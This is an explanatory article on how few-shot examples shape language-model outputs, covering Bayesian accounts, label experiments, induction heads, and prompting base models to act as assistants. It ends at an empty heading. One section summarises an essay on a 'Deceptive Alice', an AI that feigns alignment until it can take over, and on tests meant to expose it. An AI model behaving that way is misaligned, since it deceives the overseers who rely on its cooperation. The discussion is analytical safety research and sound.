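# Few-shot examples and expert-like responses from language models: how the choice of examples changes the output

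## What does it mean to steer a language model with a few examples?

Few-shot prompting means giving a language model a few worked examples before the request. Someone who wants summaries in the style of a particular newspaper can paste in three old summaries and then the new article. People also use the technique for work that takes expertise, such as criticising a research plan. For that work they often choose the examples that raters scored highest, hoping to get an answer of the same standard. How reasonable that hope is depends on how a language model turns a text into an answer.

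### Prompts, models and examples

A language model computes probabilities for the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. A sampling program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Since the weights stay fixed after training, ordinary users influence the output mainly through the prompt, which is the text they supply at the start.

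A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. Given a question, it may continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and to answer as people prefer, so it normally answers a bare question. In a base model's prompt, the examples must also establish that an answer should follow the question. Researchers use the term "in-context alignment" for getting a base model to behave like a helpful assistant through the prompt alone.

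The field's vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt contains several. Each example, also called an exemplar, is usually a request paired with an answer to imitate. In 2020 "several" meant 10 to 100 short examples, because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once. That is roughly 1,500 English words, so a single research proposal could have filled the prompt.

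In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through the text in its prompt, without changing its weights, so the change disappears when the examples are removed. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, that "learn" can mislead, since the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do. In one more formal account, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) treat in-context learning as inferring a hidden concept that the examples share.

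GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, show how examples can specify a task. A model that only continues text cannot tell that exactly one word is missing, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues put solved fill-in-the-blank items before each passage. Accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. The prompt without examples also had a different layout, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

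### The procedure, with 100 critiques

Suppose a research funder holds 100 expert critiques of past research proposals, each rated by other experts. When a new proposal arrives, the funder puts the five highest-rated critiques into a prompt with the proposals they criticise, adds the new proposal at the end, and has a model write a critique of it. Someone then scores the model's critique. The 100 critiques are the exemplar pool, the five in the prompt are the example set, and choosing the five with the highest ratings is top-rated selection.

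Collecting and rating the pool takes the most work. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest real counterpart, with 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 for centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the text), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness, clarity and irrelevant material, and also gave an overall score. Rating a short text's critique, including reading the text, took 5 to 15 minutes. Rating each of the funder's 100 critiques once would therefore take between 8 and 25 hours of expert time, and probably more because research proposals are rarely short. This work limits how many people can rate each critique. One person supplied 946 of the dataset's 1,458 ratings, so a selection of its top-rated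 critiques would largely reflect her judgment.

Prompts like this are already in use. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) contains a prompt for generating one to five criticisms of a project proposal, each quoting the sentence it criticizes, with sample criticisms for the model to follow. In one sample, the criticism is that a plan lacks test cases, and the suggested fix is a subsection that supplies them. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* gives the usual reason for including examples, which is that they can convey subtle requirements that are hard to describe. A funder may find it easier to produce five good critiques than to explain what makes them good.

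Scoring the generated critique takes either more expert time or a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Model judges are cheap, but they disagree. *Exposía* (2026), which presents a dataset of research project proposals with reviewers' feedback and scores, discusses a draft whose research question an instructor gave a 1 for being too broad. Claude Opus also gave it a 1, but Llama 3.3 gave it a 2 and described the question as clearly formulated.

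### The answer as a draw

Each generated critique is one draw from a probability distribution:

p(answer | request, example set)

The bar means "given". The request is the new proposal with its instruction, and the example set is the five exemplars in their particular order. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the request, the examples and the answer's earlier tokens. Changing the examples changes the distribution over answers, while generating again with the same examples draws another answer from the same distribution. Someone who tries one example set and likes the one critique they read has seen a single draw from one of very many possible distributions.

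There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five critiques out of 100, and each set has 120 possible orders, which makes about nine billion different prompts. Choosing the five top-rated critiques narrows the choice of critiques to one set only if no ratings tie at the cut-off. If raters use a five-point scale and twelve critiques get full marks, 792 sets of five are equally top-rated, and the choice among them has to depend on something other than quality. Selection sensitivity is how much the results vary when the examples change but the rule for ordering them stays the same. Order sensitivity is how much the results vary when the same examples appear in a different order.

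The funder therefore makes a series of choices, or leaves them to chance without noticing. The first is the pool of examples, which need not come from experts. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) compares examples written by people, generated by a model and taken from an existing dataset, and separately varies their order and their number, from 6 to 60. The funder also chooses the raters, their criteria and the number of examples. Anthropic has recommended three to five examples for its Claude models.

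Top-rated selection is only one way to choose examples. Brown and colleagues drew new random examples from a task's training data for every test question, so the quirks of any one set tended to average out. Top-rated selection puts the same five critiques in front of every request, so their quirks can affect every answer. Other rules combine scores with chance. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), which concerns prompts that pick the best model for a request, draws four examples per model at random from the cases that the model won by a margin of at least 0.4. When the task is to assign grades, it makes sense to show weak work as well as strong. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) uses two articles at each of four quality levels in a field and picks one from each pair at random for every prompt, which allows 16 example sets per field. *Temporal Stability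 and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) takes two examples for each of four categories from a pool that experts had already sorted, and keeps that pool separate from the test items. The funder needs the same precaution, so the five critiques must not include one of the new proposal.

Schulhoff and colleagues list six design decisions for a few-shot prompt: the number of examples, their order, the mix of labels, the correctness of the labels, the format, and the similarity of the examples to the request. The list does not include how highly people rated an example. Label correctness is the closest item, but it has no obvious equivalent for a critique, which can be correct throughout and still be poor.

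Sampling temperature, a number T, controls the remaining randomness by sharpening or flattening the distribution over the next token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. Some recent models no longer offer the setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a different control, "effort", which sets how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. Users of such models cannot set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness,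 so they have to generate several answers to see how much they vary.

### Two meanings of "seed"

A random seed is a number that fixes the result of a random draw. If the funder picks five critiques at random from the same 100, changing the seed changes which five are picked. *LODESTAR* (2026) reports the effect of changing the seed in training runs rather than prompts. It trained a question-answering system with seeds 42, 43 and 44, which changed only how the questions from a single pool of 1,939 were grouped and ordered. A second run with seed 42 had an average score of 0.5333 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5343 for the first, so even the same seed did not reproduce the result exactly.

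A seed example is an exemplar from which a model generates many new items. Anthropic similarly tells users that they can ask Claude for more examples based on their initial ones. The funder could turn five critiques into 500 in an afternoon. "Seed" can refer to starting text or to a random seed, and both meanings can appear in the same paper. *SEPO* (2026), on improving prompts automatically, reports averages over three random seeds and also uses a "seed schema", the starting text that its method edits. Averaging over random seeds is good practice, but it cannot correct for a poor seed example that all the runs share.

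### Three meanings of "expert-like"

When people say that examples make a model answer like an expert, they may mean the form of the answer, its content, or the judgement behind it. They often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Form covers length, tone, layout and habits such as quoting a sentence before criticizing it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* makes its strongest claim for examples here. It lists them among the most reliable ways to steer "output format, tone, and structure", and adds that they improve accuracy and consistency. Form is also the easiest of the three to measure, but the measurements can make a model look better than it is. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), which concerns aesthetic critiques, people wrote 54 words on average, while the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B wrote 281 without guidance in the prompt. A prompt that asked for three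 critiques at once reduced the length to 71 words. On a standard measure of word overlap, those critiques then scored 0.154 against the human ones, while the human critiques scored 0.147 against each other. Since the model's critiques matched the human ones more closely than the human ones matched each other, this score cannot be a measure of expertise.

Content is what an answer claims and whether those claims are correct. Cooper and colleagues give two critiques that are similar in form but differ in content. Both respond to an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore he ought to. The critiques open in almost the same words, conceding that the argument is valid but denying that it gets from "is" to "ought". One then mistakenly objects that the first premise already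 contains an "ought", when that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The other locates the hidden "ought" in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones as well. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the sound one 0.95, 1 and 1, though both got high marks for clarity. A model that learned only the style of the good critique could easily have produced the bad one.

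Judgement is the ability to tell which objections are right and which ones matter. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique a rating of 0.9. A critique can also be accurate but irrelevant, like an objection about infinite populations to a theory that explicitly covers only finite ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement directly with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. They estimate that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead tests whether models anticipate the problems and methods that a research community goes on to choose. Experts who did not know the source found the AI proposals that failed to match these choices less feasible than the human papers that failed to match. Some of those AI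 proposals might still be good ideas that nobody pursued, but a difference in taste probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

Judgement is also the hardest of the three to put into a prompt, partly because experts cannot fully describe their own. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding a few of an expert's scored examples to the prompt helped for all nine, and raised the average rate of exact matches from about 16% to 27%. In a separate method that edits the model's weights, adding the experts' written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The experts wrote those criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Their scores were also unstable. When experts rescored some proposals three months later, only 37.5% of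 the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The reported shares are all multiples of one-eighth, so the number of rescored proposals may have been very small.

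## What does a model take from the examples it is shown?

Training text comes from many kinds of author, and the opening of a document often shows which kind wrote it. A text that begins with a careful criticism of a study's sampling method will probably continue in a similar way. To predict text well, a model therefore has to infer from the words so far what kind of document it is continuing. Xie and colleagues propose that few-shot prompting relies on this ability. In their account, the funder's five critiques are evidence about who is writing, and the model continues the text as that kind of writer would.

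### Examples as evidence about the writer

Xie and colleagues use the word "concept", and the symbol θ, for the hidden source of a text. In their illustration the concept is the short encyclopedia biography, which usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Bayes' rule describes how the examples shift the probability of each concept:

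p(θ | examples) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(example | θ)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability of concept θ before the model sees any examples. Each factor p(example | θ) is the probability that a source with concept θ would produce that example, and ∏ means that these factors are multiplied together. ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each concept given the examples. The model's prediction is an average of what each concept would produce next, weighted by the posterior.

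Suppose there are only two kinds of author, experts and non-experts, and the prior probability of an expert is 1%. Suppose also that an expert is ten times as likely as a non-expert to write each example. The odds of an expert start at 1 to 99, and one example raises them to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second example raises them to 100 to 99, or about 50%, and a third to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. Each example multiplies the odds by ten, but the first adds about 8 percentage points to the probability, the second and third add about 41 each, and a fourth would add about 8.

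A factor of ten is modest for a long example. If an expert were on average 0.5% more likely than other people to write each word of a 500-word critique, an expert would be about twelve times more likely to write the whole critique. Xie and colleagues prove a related result, that errors fall as examples get longer, because the request in each example carries information, as the answer does. But the word-by-word calculation gives no special weight to the words that make a critique right, so technical vocabulary, a confident tone and a tidy layout could supply most of the evidence that an expert wrote it.

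Xie and colleagues also trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text. If the same is true of large models, examples can only select a kind of writing the model has already learned. The funder's critiques might then make expert criticism more likely, but could not supply expertise the model lacks.

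### What the idealisation leaves out

The proof behind this account makes strong assumptions. It assumes that training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes whose next token depends on an unobserved state. It also assumes that the model fits that text perfectly, that the text contains the prompt's concept, and that the number of examples grows without limit. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not show that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language produce Bayesian inference.

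Another simplification in the worked numbers is that every example counts as fresh evidence. Five critiques that the same raters picked from the same pool will resemble each other, so the fifth should add less than the first. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how evidence builds up when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes on a persona. They showed it up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fit a character, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and recorded the probability that its next answer would fit too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, as in the worked example, but the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. In their fitted model, the log odds grow with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. If α were 0.5, the 1% prior would take four examples to reach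 50% instead of two, and nine to reach 91% instead of three. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's probabilities on data left out of the fitting, so the general shape looks right, at least for yes-or-no answers.

The effect of order is harder to explain with the formula. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of the examples should not matter. Yet when Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, the accuracy of their own small model varied by 10% to 40%. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that, in larger models, examples nearer the request have more influence.

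Recent models can apply Bayes' rule when they reason step by step. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models state probabilities as evidence arrived, in games of 20 Questions and in an invented protein-classification task. The models generally violated Bayes' rule without reasoning, but with it they computed the exact posteriors in the protein task and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. These results don't extend to the effect of five critiques on the next token when the model doesn't reason first. There, Bayes' rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

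### What else the same prompt makes likely

*Conditioning Generative Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its prompt introduces the writer as "Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" and continues as an interview. The essay describes three kinds of Alice whose answers could do well on a benchmark of research tasks. Aligned Alice is a capable and helpful researcher. Deceptive Alice is an AI with other goals that plays along until it can take over. Confused Alice is a person who wrongly thinks she is the best in the world and happens to do well on the benchmark.

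Bayes' rule shows why more examples may not settle which Alice is writing. Comparing an expert with an impostor gives

p(expert | examples) / p(impostor | examples) = [p(expert) / p(impostor)] × ∏ [p(example | expert) / p(example | impostor)]

Examples distinguish two kinds of writer only to the extent that the two would write differently. If an impostor would write exactly the same examples as an expert, every factor in the product is 1, and the ratio doesn't change however many examples are shown.

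The essay addresses Confused Alice by adding evidence she could not have produced, such as correct proofs of 132 theorems. These proofs make it very likely that Alice has mathematical ability, and research ability too if the two go together. But proofs that people already know cannot be evidence of ability far beyond that of the best humans. The prompt could instead include a report that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that proof checkers and respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. The user would then have only the report, which a deceptive Alice might have arranged, so the essay suggests starting the interview by asking her for some of the proofs.

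A deceptive Alice is harder to rule out. The essay proposes describing an opportunity that only a hostile AI would take and checking whether Alice takes it. It concedes that this would miss an Alice who acts only subtly, for instance by nudging human culture over a million years. In another proposal, which doesn't involve Alice, the prompt describes a world that bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment and publishes a textbook with the solution in the year 4000. The model then writes the textbook. In the comments, one reader objects that the most likely explanation for such an improbable history may be a deceptive AI that staged it. Another doubts that a real model would simulate anything like this.

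All of this assumes a model that stays accurate whatever the prompt says, and the essay acknowledges that much depends on this assumption. The essay gives no reason to think that Deceptive Alice is likely in any existing model. Confused Alice is the more practical worry, because the training text surely contains plenty of confident but mistaken criticism. The funder could reduce that risk by choosing critiques that a fluent amateur could not have written, such as one that finds an error in a power calculation, over critiques that mainly sound authoritative.

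### Does it matter whether the answers are right?

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much a model uses the answers, or labels, in its examples. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts in which each example's label was picked at random from the possible ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, covering subjects such as sentiment and hate speech. Each prompt normally contained 16 randomly chosen examples, and most runs used five random seeds.

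The random labels did little harm. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and was still generally better than with no examples. On a smaller group of datasets, Min and colleagues also made every label wrong. MetaICL, a model trained specially to use examples, kept at least 92% of the benefit. GPT-J, a general-purpose model, kept 97% in multiple choice but lost nearly 10% in classification. They argue that the models already associate a glowing review with the word "positive", and that the examples mainly indicate which task to do. They conclude that models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels.

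Within months, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objected that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. In its tests on 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels. GPT-J's scores on a hate speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. On the tasks that seemed insensitive to labels, the model often did little better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

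Kossen and colleagues make a similar point. They measured the probabilities that models assign to labels, because accuracy depends only on which label ranks first and can miss a large fall in the probability of the correct one. They also tested every number of examples from zero to the most each model could take. When a model did better than guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always made it worse, and the harm grew with the number of examples. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest LLaMA-2 model, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, telling apart private messages written by two of the paper's authors. LLaMA-2 models learned to do this from examples alone, so the strict claim that models cannot learn a new link between inputs and labels from a prompt is false.

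Flipping the labels is a harsher test because the examples then contradict what the model learned in training. If every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", but scoring still uses the true labels, a model that follows the examples should score below 50%. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models hardly changed their answers, while the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Large models also performed well when meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the real ones. Instruction tuning seemed to weaken the ability to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never scored below chance. Not all instruction tuning has this effect, since text-davinci-002 belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family.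 *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) showed that further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels can restore the ability.

Later work finds the same weakness in smaller models. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that examples alone still work badly with flipped labels, and that changing the weights works much better. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels about 52% of the time on two sentiment datasets, which is close to guessing. In a two-label task, the true label and the flipped one always differ, so no prediction could match both, yet the paper treats the absence of such predictions as revealing.

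Random labels also have the advantage of variety. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with up to 8 billion weights eight examples that all had the same label. When the right answer was the other label, accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% for a balanced mix. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were misleading and zero when all eight were. When Liu used five nonsense words as labels, four models assigned those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and the sensible answer less than 0.2%.

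Liu takes the nonsense result as evidence against the inference account, arguing that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. That conclusion seems hasty, because after eight examples that end in nonsense words, a good guesser would expect the ninth to end in one too. Whether or not Liu is right, if all five of the funder's top-rated critiques conclude that the proposal has a fatal flaw, the model may well find a fatal flaw in the sixth. This prediction goes beyond Liu's evidence, which comes from short labels such as "dog" or "very positive" and mostly from base models. In one instruction-tuned model, the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points.

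### What happens inside the model

In these models, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, and A appears again, these heads raise the probability of B. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) describes this mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues identified in 2022. If five example critiques in a prompt all follow the heading "Main weakness" with "The proposal assumes", the mechanism favours the same opening in the sixth.

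Copying contributes to few-shot performance, but more copying does not guarantee better results. Sabry and Belz cite Crosbie and Shutova, who disabled a small share of the strongest induction heads and reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Sabry and Belz added short copied sequences to the training text of models with up to a billion weights. This made the induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot performance.

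A model that has seen "apple" paired with "red" can give the right colour for a fruit that none of the examples mention. Copying also cannot explain this, because the model needs some internal summary of the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds that earlier researchers had found. A task vector is the model's internal state at the last token of a few-shot prompt. To get a function vector, researchers take the attention heads that matter most for a task, average each head's output over many prompts, and add up the averages. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt in which the few-shot performance of larger models depended mainly on the heads behind function vectors. These heads may develop from induction heads during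 training. Most of this research uses tasks with very short answers, such as giving a colour or capitalising a word, so it is unclear whether a model can form the same kind of summary from five example research critiques.

Examples can also change whether a model uses information it has already inferred. Matsutani and colleagues placed fruit names on a hidden grid and gave models a random walk across it, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits in which each was next to the one before. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. They did poorly without solved examples and improved as the number of examples rose to 32, even though each example arranged the fruits differently and so could not reveal the answer. A simple statistical readout recovered the grid from the models' internal states equally well with and without examples. But erasing that information hurt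 performance more when examples were present, so the examples had apparently made the models rely on it more. This greater reliance accounted for only part of the improvement, since the examples also allowed shortcuts such as eliminating candidates.

In Liu's experiments the examples had the opposite effect. Midway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a similar readout gave the correct answer almost every time, even when all eight examples had misleading labels. The later layers then replaced that answer with the label from the examples.

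Early examples can also interfere with later ones. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to continue numerical patterns. Each prompt began with points from a linear function and switched to points from a quadratic one. The more linear points came first, the worse the models predicted the quadratic function. Adding quadratic points reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last. Rød and colleagues caution that results from such small networks are little guide to the size of the effect in large language models. They also cite a related result in which the chat model Vicuna-13B answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when eight stories shared one. A funder who mixes critiques written to different standards might see similar interference, but none of this research tested that.

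### Which features of an example carry over

The clearest evidence is that models take format from the examples. When Min and colleagues showed only inputs or only labels, models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. When they kept the pairing but used random sentences with random labels, MetaICL still got 95% of the usual benefit in classification. Models also pick up the topic, since replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. They pick up the range of possible answers too. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly.

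How much the correctness of the examples matters depends on the model and the task. Larger models make more use of correct labels and are also more easily misled by wrong ones. There is less evidence on prompts that include worked reasoning, for example on mathematics problems. In a study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, cited by Min and colleagues, reasoning taken from a different example did serious harm to performance, while wrong equations did less harm than expected. Those models seem to have needed reasoning that was about the question, even if it contained mistakes.

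Many users most want to control length and tone, but none of these experiments measured whether a model's answers match its examples in either. Under the inference account they should, because length and tone both help to show what kind of writer produced an example. The closest evidence is that LLaMA-2 could tell two authors apart by their messages and Llama-3.1 could adopt a character's opinions, though in both cases the model only had to produce a label or a yes or no. Min and colleagues suspected that correct example answers might be unnecessary for longer writing as well, but left the question open. A fair test would need examples whose answers do not fit their questions but otherwise look just like good ones.

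## Can a few examples make an untuned model answer like a trained assistant?

Most people want whole answers from a model, and research on in-context alignment tests these rather than labels, single words or yes-or-no replies, which are more convenient to test. The research starts from base models, so any resemblance to an assistant has to come from the prompt or from what the model learned by predicting text.

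### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) gave base models a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before they had any tests to design it for.

The team then wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer a model favoured. They tried models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. The prompt raised the scores, especially for larger models. The prompted models also often refused dangerous requests, even though none of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant doing so, and their harmlessness scores improved. This fits the inference account of Xie and colleagues. If the examples point to a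 courteous and careful assistant, the model can fill in the rest of that character from its training text.

The prompt made small models worse at writing code, though it helped models with 13 and 52 billion weights. It also took up space in every request. To save that space, Askell and colleagues trained a model to give, without the prompt, the same probabilities that the original model gave with it. They call this context distillation, and it differs from training on the prompt's text. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on that list doesn't predict 64 straight away and only continues the pattern once someone starts counting. The distilled model did slightly worse than the prompted one, which people preferred about 53% of the time when they compared the two.

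Askell and colleagues did not expect prompts to be enough. They thought a prompt might only get a model to imitate a blend of its training text, and they worried that its honesty would be imitated too. For example, an assistant might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Their results gave some support to this worry, since the models scored best on the honesty questions but still made things up in conversation.

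### Three restyled examples

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used different examples for each request. A search program found the nine or so most similar requests in a pool of 9,716 and put them in the prompt, along with answers from GPT-3.5. With no examples, the base model Llama-2-13B beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 11.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. With retrieved examples it won 78.4%, compared with 84.1% for Meta's tuned version. Random examples from the same pool brought it to 62.9%, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on finding similar requests.

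Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used the same three examples for every request. The whole prompt for their method, URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"), is 671 words long and begins with a system prompt, a general instruction to be helpful, honest and safe. Restyling means rewriting plain answers in the manner of ChatGPT. A plain answer to a question about common types of renewable energy might begin "Solar energy, wind energy". The restyled answer opens with a greeting, followed by a numbered list with a topic and some details in each item. In another example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer combines a refusal with sympathy and a suggestion to go to the authorities.

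The idea came from a comparison between Llama-2-7B and its tuned version. Lin and colleagues had the tuned model answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. It ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences clustered near the start of answers and in words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", while the models' predictions mostly matched on words that conveyed facts. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment training mainly teaches a style.

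Zhou and colleagues had proposed this earlier in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities by predicting text, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. Their evidence was a model that did well after further training on just 1,000 good examples.

The token comparison supports the hypothesis less than it seems. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had begun, so the tuned model had already determined how the answer began. The comparison shows that a base model can continue like an assistant once it has been given a start, which is a good reason to try a prompt. But a few changed tokens can matter a great deal. If 6% of the tokens in a 200-token answer differ, the answer could take a different course at 12 points.

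To test URIAL, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with no examples, 3.18 with plain ones and 4.33 with URIAL, a little below the 4.47 of its tuned version. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did, Mistral-7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama-2-70B by 4.74 to 4.67. Eight examples did about as well as three. Mistral-7B scored 4.64 with a different set of three, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that URIAL is robust to the choice of examples, though one alternative set is weak evidence.

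Some of these criteria measure the qualities that restyling adds. Llama-2-7B's engagement score rose from 3.23 with plain examples to 4.65 with URIAL, and its factuality score rose from 3.56 to 4.16. But a model judge may well give a fluent, organised answer a higher factuality score even if it is no more accurate.

URIAL also combines a system prompt, a layout and examples. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested every combination of these three parts on Llama-2 models. The examples mattered most by a wide margin. The 7-billion-weight model scored at least 4.19 whenever it had them, while the 70-billion-weight model never scored above 3.81 without them. Replacing the handwritten answers with GPT-4's answers to the same three questions made the two smaller models worse and the largest one mostly better.

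### A harder test for URIAL

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and on an established benchmark, MT-Bench. Only 8% of the questions in the earlier test had come from MT-Bench. The benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives results for five of the models.

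| Model | First answer, base with URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, base with URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat tuning only on first answers, and only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Using a newer base model did not reliably help. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 over the two answers, while the older Llama-2-70B averaged 7.11. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples may differ from model to model, and Lin and colleagues chose theirs before the newer models were available.

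The gap also depended on the subject. With URIAL, Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.00 on humanities questions, fairly close to the tuned model's 9.80. In maths it scored 3.25, compared with 6.50 for the tuned model.

Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. With those settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The bare model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while its score with URIAL held steady at almost every setting and the tuned model scored about the same at all of them. A base model gives some probability to many poor continuations, and sampling at high temperatures picks them more often. Tuning seems to remove much of that risk.

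### What the examples have to get right

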